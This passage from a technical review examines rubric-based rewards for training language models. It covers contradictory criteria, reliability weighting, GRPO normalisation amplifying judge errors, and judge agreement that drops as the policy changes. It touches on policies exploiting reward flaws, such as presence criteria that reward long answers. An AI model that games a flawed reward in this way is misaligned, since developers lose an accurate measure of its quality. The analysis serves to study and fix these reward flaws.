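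These results suggest that the timing of changes to the criteria matters more than the final wording. A criterion aimed at a habit that appears late in training does little while the policy is still making more basic mistakes. But the comparison includes only a few runs, and ordinary variation between them could account for some of the gap.

Revision can also introduce new faults. Gerek and colleagues found that two rubrics from the same model can rank answers differently, and this risk recurs each time a method generates new criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a task about recognising humour in video clips. Three initial criteria were written on the wrong assumption that a clip was humorous, and two later ones rewarded arguing that it was not. When criteria contradict each other, their points cancel and the answers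 get nearly equal scores. GRPO then amplifies the small differences that remain, including judge errors. A 9-billion-parameter model both wrote and applied the criteria in that experiment, so stronger models might write fewer contradictory criteria.

Updating the rubric during training may not correct the bias towards presence either. Ryu and colleagues tested a method that adds criteria at every step by comparing the current policy's answers with the untrained model's. Training with this method, like training with the ordinary reward, lowered the share of absence criteria that answers met. A changing rubric also means that rewards at steps 100 and 400 can't be compared, so the developer needs a fixed set of criteria, kept out of training, to measure progress.

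### Weighting criteria by their reliability

Another approach keeps unreliable criteria but gives them less weight. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that includes a reliability value for each criterion and ignores any criterion below 0.8, but its experiments set every value to 1. Reliability weighting therefore can't explain why the resulting policy beat one trained on an ordinary rubric reward by 2.6 points on a test of research questions. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) proposes weights based on how uncertain the judge is about each criterion, but for comparing finished answers rather than for training.

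Yazdani and colleagues come closest to a test, using discrimination estimates to reduce the influence of criteria with erratic verdicts. When they corrupted some of the verdicts, the ranking of pairs of answers reversed less often under their reward than under the rubric author's points. Estimating discrimination for each criterion also gave larger gains than treating all criteria alike. These results show that such weights can make scores more stable, but they don't show that the weights produce a better policy.

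Lowering a criterion's weight also fails when a false credit breaks a tie, which is where a single error does the most harm. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the false signal the same whatever the weight. Ignoring the criterion would prevent this, and so would leaving out the division, as Weng and colleagues do. Without the division, cutting the criterion in the fever rubric from 5 points to 1 would reduce the false signal from 0.44 to 0.15.

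Huang and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion separately before combining them, which gives rare verdicts extra influence even when the group isn't tied. If only one answer in eight meets a criterion, its rescaled score is 3.0 units above the rest, compared with a gap of 2.0 units when half of the answers meet it.

Criteria with equal weights can still affect the reward unequally, even when the judge makes no errors. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that give a continuous score based on the probability of each verdict. Suppose meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. With equal weights, the first has four times the effect on the reward. Any reliability weight would be applied on top of this difference, so developers need to check how much each criterion changes the reward.

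Weighting by agreement would also shift points towards the easily judged presence criteria that already encourage long answers. Agreement measured before training can also go out of date. In the fever example, the criterion on urgent signs had a kappa of 0.90 before training, so it would have received a high weight and kept it even as kappa fell to 0.08. To detect the drop, a developer would have to measure agreement again on the current policy's answers, using people or judges that don't share the training judge's error.
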